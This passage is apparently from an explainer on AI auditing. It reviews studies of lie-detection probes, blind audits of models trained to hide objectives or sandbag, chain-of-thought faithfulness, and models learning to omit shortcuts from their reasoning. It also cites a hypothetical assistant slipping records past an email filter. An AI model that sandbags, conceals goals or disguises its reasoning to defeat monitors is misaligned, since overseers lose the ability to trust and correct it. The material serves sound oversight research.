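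AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no decision, regardless of how many queries she made or how large her probe was. She could tell that a "yes" was wrong only if she already knew the correct answer. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. In the experiment, the activations also came from the substitute input, so they didn't match the auditor's query.

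These gains raise the average only to about 0.7, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. If an auditor has reason to suspect that a company is substituting responses, collecting more bare decisions won't establish whether it is.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and dishonest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the standing instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

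The table gives the average AUROC over 64 runs with the largest probe. Every column includes a summary of the model's output probabilities, so even the "no hidden layer" column requires grey-box access.

| Audited model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
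| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, an auditor scores 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. An auditor with only the text of 3,000 replies scores 0.86.

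The number of extra transcripts needed to match access to one hidden layer differs between models. On Gemma, 2,900 extra transcripts help about as much as one hidden layer, and on Mistral they help more. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer give much worse results than 100 transcripts with one, so an access rule calibrated on Gemma would be wrong for Qwen. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average, though Mistral kept benefiting from them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, did about as well as the best neural probe in almost every case.

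An auditor can't tell from a detector's AUROC alone, even one as high as 0.98, how many false alarms to expect. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The detector flags 95 of them along with 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

The experiments also simplify auditing. The simulated auditors train on examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks, and they can't choose their next query based on the last one. The classifiers in the fairness and swapping tasks are tiny. The contour plots are optimistic because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, selected by test score. With the reply text alone and a small probe, Mistral's best run reached 0.806, while the average was 0.777. The experiments may understate the value of extra data,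 since each statement appears in 6 to 12 transcripts and the largest samples mostly repeat statements already in smaller ones. Access here means reading activations, so the experiments didn't test what an auditor gains from altering them, or from the weights or the training data.

### Lies the probe had not seen

Goyal, Cen and Ho then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from *Liars' Bench*. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character.

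With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47, while those for Qwen reached 0.74. Probes for those first two models that used the output probabilities but no hidden layers did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56. For probes that used hidden layers, increasing the training data from 100 transcripts to 3,000 lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, even though it raised the score on familiar ones.

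This is probably because the lies used to train the probe came with an instruction to lie. The instruction leaves traces in the activations, and a probe can learn to recognise those traces without learning anything about lying in general. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its smallest fall was on lies about character, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

Kretschmar and colleagues had already found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes the same weakness and notes that detectors generalize especially poorly to new kinds of lie when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that internal access helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already settles the question. Detectors therefore add least when the transcript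 is enough and fail most often when an auditor would rely on them, which complicates the case for internal access.

Lies that a model learned in training are harder still to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models that they had instructed to lie and on 13 that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. The fourth, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored highest on trained lies, at 0.82. However, the experimenters had checked each hidden belief by looking for it in the chain of thought, which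 favoured a detector that read the same text.

Cooney and colleagues also re-examined a prominent earlier result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. The released code contained a discrepancy in how it set the threshold, and after correction the probe caught 73.2% of lies. Seth and Sankarapu probably drew on this study for the 95–99% figure they cited in favour of internal access. If so, their case is weaker than it looked.

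More encouragingly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detected sabotage and lies that the model had not put into words. The probes were trained on an unusually varied set of falsehoods and tested on data quite unlike it. The variety of falsehoods may matter more than the number of transcripts, though *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites evidence that a probe matched to one type of deception detects that type better.

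### How much a probe adds to reading the transcript

A probe that scores well is still of little use if an auditor reading the transcripts would have caught the same lies. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) therefore proposed judging probes by their "black-to-white performance boost", the difference in performance between a monitor given the transcript plus the probe's scores and one given the transcript alone. If the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.90 from text and 0.92 with the probe, the boost would be 0.02, whatever the probe scored by itself.

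Goyal, Cen and Ho summarise the result as a weak advantage for white-box deception probes. *Telling FIBS* describes the wider literature as mixed. Probes matched or beat text-based monitors in many tasks, including judging from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe, but didn't help in some others. The boost from adding probes to a text-based monitor is the better guide for access policy, because an auditor will nearly always have the transcripts.

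Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examine a related trap. If a tool helps an auditor to work out a model's hidden rule, the auditor might have learned the same thing by asking the model a better question. They call this the elicitation confounder, and they put a limit on how much a tool can really add. Let *I* be the information, in natural units, that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has from the transcript, the model's explanation and the new input. Then the gain in the best achievable accuracy is at most

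√(*I* / 2)

If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, it can add nothing.

The researchers then trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule could depend on up to four of ten named fields, such as a car's price and colour. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor received ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest.

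When the models explained themselves truthfully, an auditor who asked for the explanation correctly predicted 81.8% of decisions, and no internal tool did better. When the explanations were false, asking for them lowered accuracy to 73.1%, below the 75.0% the auditor reached from the decisions alone. The best internal tool, which used gradients, reached 78.7% on the models with false explanations and 79.7% on the models with no explanation training, where decisions alone also gave 75.0%. Its advantage over decisions alone was about 10 points when the auditor had only three decisions to learn from.

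The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which fields were in the input and their values, while gradients detected which fields affected the decision. Gradients helped more with identifying the relevant fields than with predicting decisions, since an auditor can know that price matters without knowing the cut-off. An audit that only needs to establish whether ethnicity affects a decision might therefore gain more from internal access than the accuracy figures suggest. However, the models had only two billion parameters and followed tidy rules, so these effects may differ in size in larger systems.

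### Teams that search for a planted behaviour

A simulated auditor knows what to look for, whereas in a blind auditing exercise one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group has to discover it. In an influential exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal this objective. One technique in the study was to have the model write the user's next message, which can reveal knowledge that it hides when it answers as an assistant.

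*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho write that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries through an interface did not.

This exercise is evidence that deeper access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but it doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. The weights let a team study the model's internals, while the training data might let it read about the behaviour without examining those internals. Separating the two effects would have required a team with the weights but no training data, and another with the data but only query access. It would also have required several teams of each kind, because the failure of a single query-only team might reflect its skill or luck. A regulator therefore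 can't conclude from this exercise that handing over the weights would have been enough.

The UK AI Security Institute widened one team's access partway through an audit, as reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately hiding their abilities in tests. Two were, and the other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for deployment, Cedar, was one of the two sandbaggers.

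The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question made its scores jump, and their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one harmless model. But they became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had identified before, so they finished with two right out of five.

The auditors did not make full use of their access in either phase. Deception probes at first pointed to a sandbagger, but the harmless models' habits also set off the probes, and the auditors didn't trust the readings. Later, they ran out of time to fine-tune the other sandbagger on the one test where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later judged that this would probably have exposed it. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove sandbagging.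 The exercise had too few models (five) and teams (one) to give reliable success rates, and the auditors received extra time along with the extra access.

### What tools reveal and what auditors conclude

Human auditing teams are scarce, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat a blind exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

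The researchers planted a behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They trained the model on discreet replies to prevent confessions, and in the stricter version they also penalised replies that gave the behaviour away. The auditing agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every set-up and had one extra tool in most of them. It could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each set-up had 16 runs on every model.

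| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that prompted the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A tool that altered activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

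The three best tools worked without access to the model's interior, but the agent had to control the format of the input or the opening of the reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An agreement that provides "black-box access" through the public product might leave out these controls.

The five internal tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, one of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. With each of two helper-model tools, 15 of 16 runs on the same model succeeded.

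A model's training affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training against confession. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone. A company that tested its auditors only on the easy models would overestimate what they could find.

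Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. When it could have the model continue raw text but had to write the openings itself, it never used this option in two-thirds of runs. Other tools distracted it. For example, the honesty tool often led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but misread it. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

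The sandbagging auditors had a similar problem with their probe readings, so the gap isn't limited to a small AI agent. A stronger agent might narrow it. Still, a study that reports only what a tool can detect will tend to overstate what an auditor would achieve with it. An access requirement also has to allow for the time and expertise auditors need to interpret what they receive.

### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

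Nearly all this evidence comes from behaviours that experimenters planted, because otherwise no one would know the right answer. Planted behaviours can be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, and an auditor may notice content there that is unrelated to the prompt. For example, if the activations keep representing the same word and it appears nowhere in the conversation, the auditor has a good clue that someone trained the model to hide that word.

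Planted behaviours can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models could underperform without planning it in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have read it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors who saw only outputs succeeded more often with models that stated their planted bias in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

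The experimenters may also not have planted the lies they intended to. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models trained to conceal something and found limited evidence that most of them held the belief they were meant to hide. A model may simply have learned to answer certain questions with a denial. If so, a lie detector that doesn't flag the denial hasn't necessarily failed, and one that does may have detected something other than a lie.

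In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picked out surprising replies. It then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed them "a" and "b". A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

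The experimenters then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped to find planted behaviours in earlier work. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the models under study, and this was true of predictors from all three companies tested. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output included an explicit causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

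This result is limited because Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviours that a change to the prompt would explain, and an auditor can investigate those without internal access. They also barred the agents from altering activations, since that would come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. Internal tools might do better where no clean edit to the prompt exists, as when an auditor suspects that a model behaved well because it recognised a test. But in such cases the auditor usually has no independent way to check the tools' results.

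Success rates on planted behaviours don't measure how likely an auditor is to find a natural flaw. In *AuditBench* the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. In an ordinary audit nobody knows how many flaws a model has, or whether they resemble the planted ones. The models in the experiment also had real quirks from their original training, but an agent that reported one of those got no credit. These experiments are better at exposing weak methods. If an auditor can't find a behaviour that someone deliberately planted, her failure to find a natural flaw is weak evidence that the model has none.

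### Setting an access requirement from the results

Suppose a regulator is deciding what access to require for checking the claim that a model doesn't lie to customers. She should first decide how well the audit has to perform, preferably as the share of lies it must catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The published results mostly use AUROC, so she might instead require an average AUROC of at least 0.95 on each of the four language models in the study by Goyal, Cen and Ho. Setting the target for each model separately keeps good results on Qwen from offsetting poor ones on Mistral.

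She can then look for the least demanding combinations that reach the target. Without access to hidden layers, no amount of data tested in the study is enough. With the largest probe, the auditor needs 1,800 transcripts if she sees one hidden layer, 1,000 if she sees two, and 300 if she sees five. The regulator therefore has no reason to demand every layer. She could let the company choose among these combinations, because a company that is reluctant to expose more of its model may prefer to supply more transcripts.

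Next she should check the same combinations on cases unlike the training examples. For the new kinds of lie, even full access and 3,000 transcripts gave an average of only 0.67. So none of the combinations supports the general claim that the model doesn't lie, and asking for more layers would not change this. She can narrow the claim to lies the model tells under instruction, or she can treat the probe's alarms as leads for further investigation without counting the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty.

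Measuring how much access helps auditors check a claim about hidden behaviour would require blind exercises. These should include models trained in several different ways, and some harmless models so that researchers can count false accusations. Some auditors should see only outputs, but have the best available prompting tools and as much time as everyone else. Otherwise researchers will mistake gains from better questions or longer work for gains from internal access. They should also vary access to weights and access to training data separately, since a company may be willing to provide only one.

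The regulator should base the requirement on the hardest models in the exercise, because nobody knows which of them a future system will most resemble. She should also specify the conditions that made the access useful, including working time, control over input formats and permission to fine-tune. If no combination reaches the target, she should require a weaker claim. When new models or better tools appear, someone has to repeat the comparison, because trade-offs measured on one model may not hold for the next.

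## Testing a model's stated reasons against what changed its answer

Anthropic researchers asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces the calculation through the model's activations and shows that one path instead estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out only its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The model had probably learned the explanation from people who wrote down how they add, and learned the calculation separately.

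An auditor who has only inputs, outputs and written reasoning can't see those paths, but she can still check whether the factors a model names are the ones that change its answer. Researchers call this agreement faithfulness. The addition case also shows the limit of this check. If she changes 59 to 58, the answer changes, so the model's explanation passes because it names the right numbers, even though it is wrong about how the model combined them. This may be enough for a loan audit, where the auditor often needs to know only whether the postcode affected the decision.

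### How to run a matched-input test

The auditor first chooses a factor that she can add or remove without changing anything else. Suppose some of the bank's loan applications carry a note that a branch manager supports the applicant. She takes 1,000 applications and prepares two versions of each, one with the note and one without. It helps to pick a factor that the model has some reason to leave out of its explanations. The explanations will probably mention debt whenever it affects the decision, but that wouldn't show that they also mention favouritism when it does.

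The model's answers can also change at random, so if she runs each version only once, she will fault some explanations for omitting a note that had no effect. She can instead run each version 20 times and compare the refusal rates. If the model refuses 17 times without the note and 4 times with it, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a difference of 12 to 9 could easily be chance. She also needs a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, which could wrongly flag about 50 of 1,000 pairs even if the note had no effect in any of them. Setting the temperature to zero would make the answers more repeatable, but the bank may not run its model that way.

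Finally, she reads an explanation from the version with the note, picked at random from the runs that gave that version's usual decision. She should decide beforehand what counts as naming the factor. "The file includes a manager's note" only repeats the input, whereas "the manager's support outweighs the high debt" gives the note as a reason. Another language model can do this grading if she checks a sample by hand. If the model writes both a chain of thought and an explanation for the customer, she should score them separately, since the model may name the note in one and not the other.

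### What recall and precision tell an auditor

Suppose the note changes the decision in 200 of the 1,000 pairs, after the correction for chance, and the results are as follows.

| | Explanation names the note | Explanation omits the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note changes the decision | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Note leaves the decision unchanged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of decisive cases in which the explanation names the factor, which is here 50 out of 200, or 25%. Precision is the share of cases naming the factor in which it was decisive, which is here 50 out of 90, or 56%.

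The auditor learns from recall that an omission is weak evidence that the note didn't matter. Before she reads any explanation, the chance that the note decided a given application is 20%. Among the 910 explanations that omit the note, it was decisive in 150, or about 16%, so an omission should hardly change her estimate. A mention raises the chance from 20% to 56%, which is a good reason to investigate that application but not enough to support a finding about it.

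Precision falls when the factor rarely changes the decision, just as a lie detector's alarms are less often correct when few people are lying. If the note changed only 50 decisions in 1,000 and the model named it at the same rates as before, precision would be about 21%, while recall would stay at 25%.

The 40 mentions in the second row aren't necessarily false. The note may have lowered the chance of refusal from 40% to 30% without changing the usual decision, or the application may have had two reasons for approval, either of which would have been enough. Comparing refusal rates instead of usual decisions will detect the first case but not always the second. The 150 omissions are harder to excuse, because in each, removing the note reverses the decision.

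At this sample size, recall is uncertain by about ±6 percentage points and precision by about ±10. Neither estimate applies to a factor she hasn't tested, because a model might mention managers' notes fairly often and ethnicity almost never.

### Experiments with planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one set-up, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models often switched to (A) when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for it. Across 13 tasks, planted cues such as this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

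These were older models that hadn't learned to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying the answer had been obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

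They corrected for chance without running every question many times. Suppose each question has four options, and the model switches from an unhinted answer to the hinted one in 30% of questions and to a different unhinted one in 6%. There are two other unhinted options, so random changes lead to each of them about 3% of the time and should lead to the hinted option about as often. Chance therefore accounts for roughly 3 of the 30 percentage points, and the hint caused about 90% of the switches to the hinted option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 27% of all switches to that option, the corrected rate is 27% divided by 0.9, or 30%.

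The same study trained models in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. An auditor reading only that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the exploitation in those five environments.

Models that reason at length still do better on this test than those that don't. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues found only 39% for DeepSeek-R1, probably because they used different cues. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study, Chua and Evans used only cues that invite flattery, on one set of questions.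 Recall therefore depends on the kind of factor and the task as well as the model, and a company that reports only a single faithfulness score leaves out most of what an auditor needs to interpret it.

A more basic objection is that such tests compare outputs with other outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring consistency, without examining how the model works inside. The addition case shows that this is true, but it matters less for omissions. If adding a hint reliably changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the auditor can conclude, without knowing the mechanism, that the explanation is incomplete.

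### Reports that ought to stay the same

Auditors can also reverse the matched-input test by changing something that shouldn't affect a self-report and checking that the report stays the same. Szeider (2026) did this with models' reports about their own condition in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every action, the model also had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

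In half of the main runs, the model had a tool that supposedly cleared "internal caches" and returned it to a neutral state. In the other half, it had a tool that checked the system's status. Neither tool affected the task, which was impossible throughout. After the models used the reset tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, and in all four models the fall was larger than after the status check. In one typical case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (a rating of 3).

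Szeider then separated the tool's description from the message it returned. Pairing the soothing description with a neutral message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version, so the description accounted for most of the effect. An instruction to treat such language as cosmetic and report only on progress did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

The models chose when to reset, so they may have done it when their ratings were at a peak and likely to fall anyway. The status-check comparison only partly controls for this, because models may use that tool at other moments. Szeider also acknowledges that the reports may be unfaithful, or that the description may have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. Telling these apart requires testing whether the report is grounded. In either case, an auditor shouldn't accept "I feel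 more confident now" as evidence that a task is going better.

### Reasoning that a model needs and reasoning it can do without

Hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing much down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) objects to drawing general conclusions from them. The paper distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can follow a professor's hint without working anything out, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the text. When Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with a harder version of the unwanted behaviour, which the model could carry out only by working through several steps, its written reasoning showed what it was doing. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as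 detailed strategies written by people.

This is a good reply when the worry is a complicated plan. An AI assistant that has to get a thousand customer records past an email filter will probably need to write down some of the steps. The reply helps the loan auditor much less, because preferring one postcode over another takes no steps. Emmons and colleagues accept this, and name auditing for bias as a case where unfaithful reasoning remains a problem.

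If the company allows it, an auditor can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by switching the reasoning off. If the model's loan decisions stay the same 98% of the time, it doesn't need the text for them, and she should rely on matched inputs instead. The model does need the text for a long planning task if its accuracy there falls from 90% to 20%.

Even then, the words may not describe the model's computation. Writing more tokens lets a model do more computation, whatever the tokens are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this scaffolding, and distinguishes it from rationalisation and from hidden codes, where the choice of words carries information that a reader can't see. The paper argues that no single test catches all three. Matched inputs expose rationalisation, but to detect the other two, an auditor has to edit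 the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several of these edits with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. If a model reaches the same answer despite a serious inserted mistake, it wasn't relying on that step. If its performance drops after a rewording that keeps the meaning, the exact wording affected its answers.

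Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, formalize part of this argument. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *O* the output. They show that successful monitoring depends on the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*), which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. For the application that a model refuses 73% of the time, the uncertainty about its decision is 0.84 bits. The reasoning removes all of this uncertainty if it always leads to the decision that follows, and none if the model writes the same paragraph whatever it decides.

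A high value can still occur with a recall of zero. A loan model biased by postcode could write "the debt is too high" before every refusal and "the debt is manageable" before every approval. Its reasoning would then predict its decisions perfectly without ever mentioning the postcode.

### Why an auditor needs the training history

If a chain of thought doesn't mention a shortcut, the model may not have taken one, or it may have learned in training not to mention shortcuts. The text looks the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to know whether any reward or penalty during training depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

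In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts declined, with related terms appearing 61% less often, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that is reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

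In the terms of the matched-input test, recall for shortcuts fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. An auditor who had measured recall at the start and then relied on the finished model's reasoning would have been too confident. Counting words would have misled her more, because the 61% drop in wording would have looked like a large improvement in behaviour. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46.

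In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Both findings come from small-scale training outside any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a released system.

OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research broadly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. So pressure on reasoning doesn't always do measurable harm, but in both cases outsiders could assess the danger only because the company disclosed what had happened.

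Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's explanations. Chua and Evans found evidence that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, make its explanations less faithful, perhaps because they give higher scores to answers that read well than to ones that mention an odd influence. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it never penalised a chain of thought for mentioning shortcuts, even though its training had discouraged such mentions.

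### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and its controllability, meaning its ability to reshape its reasoning when asked to. Both properties make reasoning a worse guide to behaviour. Models that predict text better after pre-training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can identify what a model is doing, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

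This weakens the reply that Emmons and colleagues gave, because models need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially less monitorable than earlier models and could complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

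Models' control over their chains of thought has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors, while Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had very strong control, which nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can disguise its reasoning may never do so, but auditors can no longer cite inability as a reason to believe that it doesn't.

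Some reasoning has also become harder to read. Davies and Bearman describe frontier models that use words in ways unnatural to a human reader, and note that in one incident report OpenAI attached plain-language interpretations to excerpts of agents' reasoning. They propose having a language model score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) and calibrating it against human ratings. An auditor running a matched-input test also needs such a score, because if neither she nor her grader can follow the text, they will count a factor the model did name as an omission and underestimate recall.

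The evidence is mixed. Google still describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than that of past models. Anthropic's audits of its own models continue to find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the more powerful ones. Companies define and measure these properties differently, so auditors can't use published scores to rank models from different companies.

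### Ways to keep written reasoning useful

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If so, the ability to monitor reasoning is worth some effort to preserve. The main proposals are to give auditors the raw reasoning, to make developers disclose training pressure on it, and to limit that pressure.

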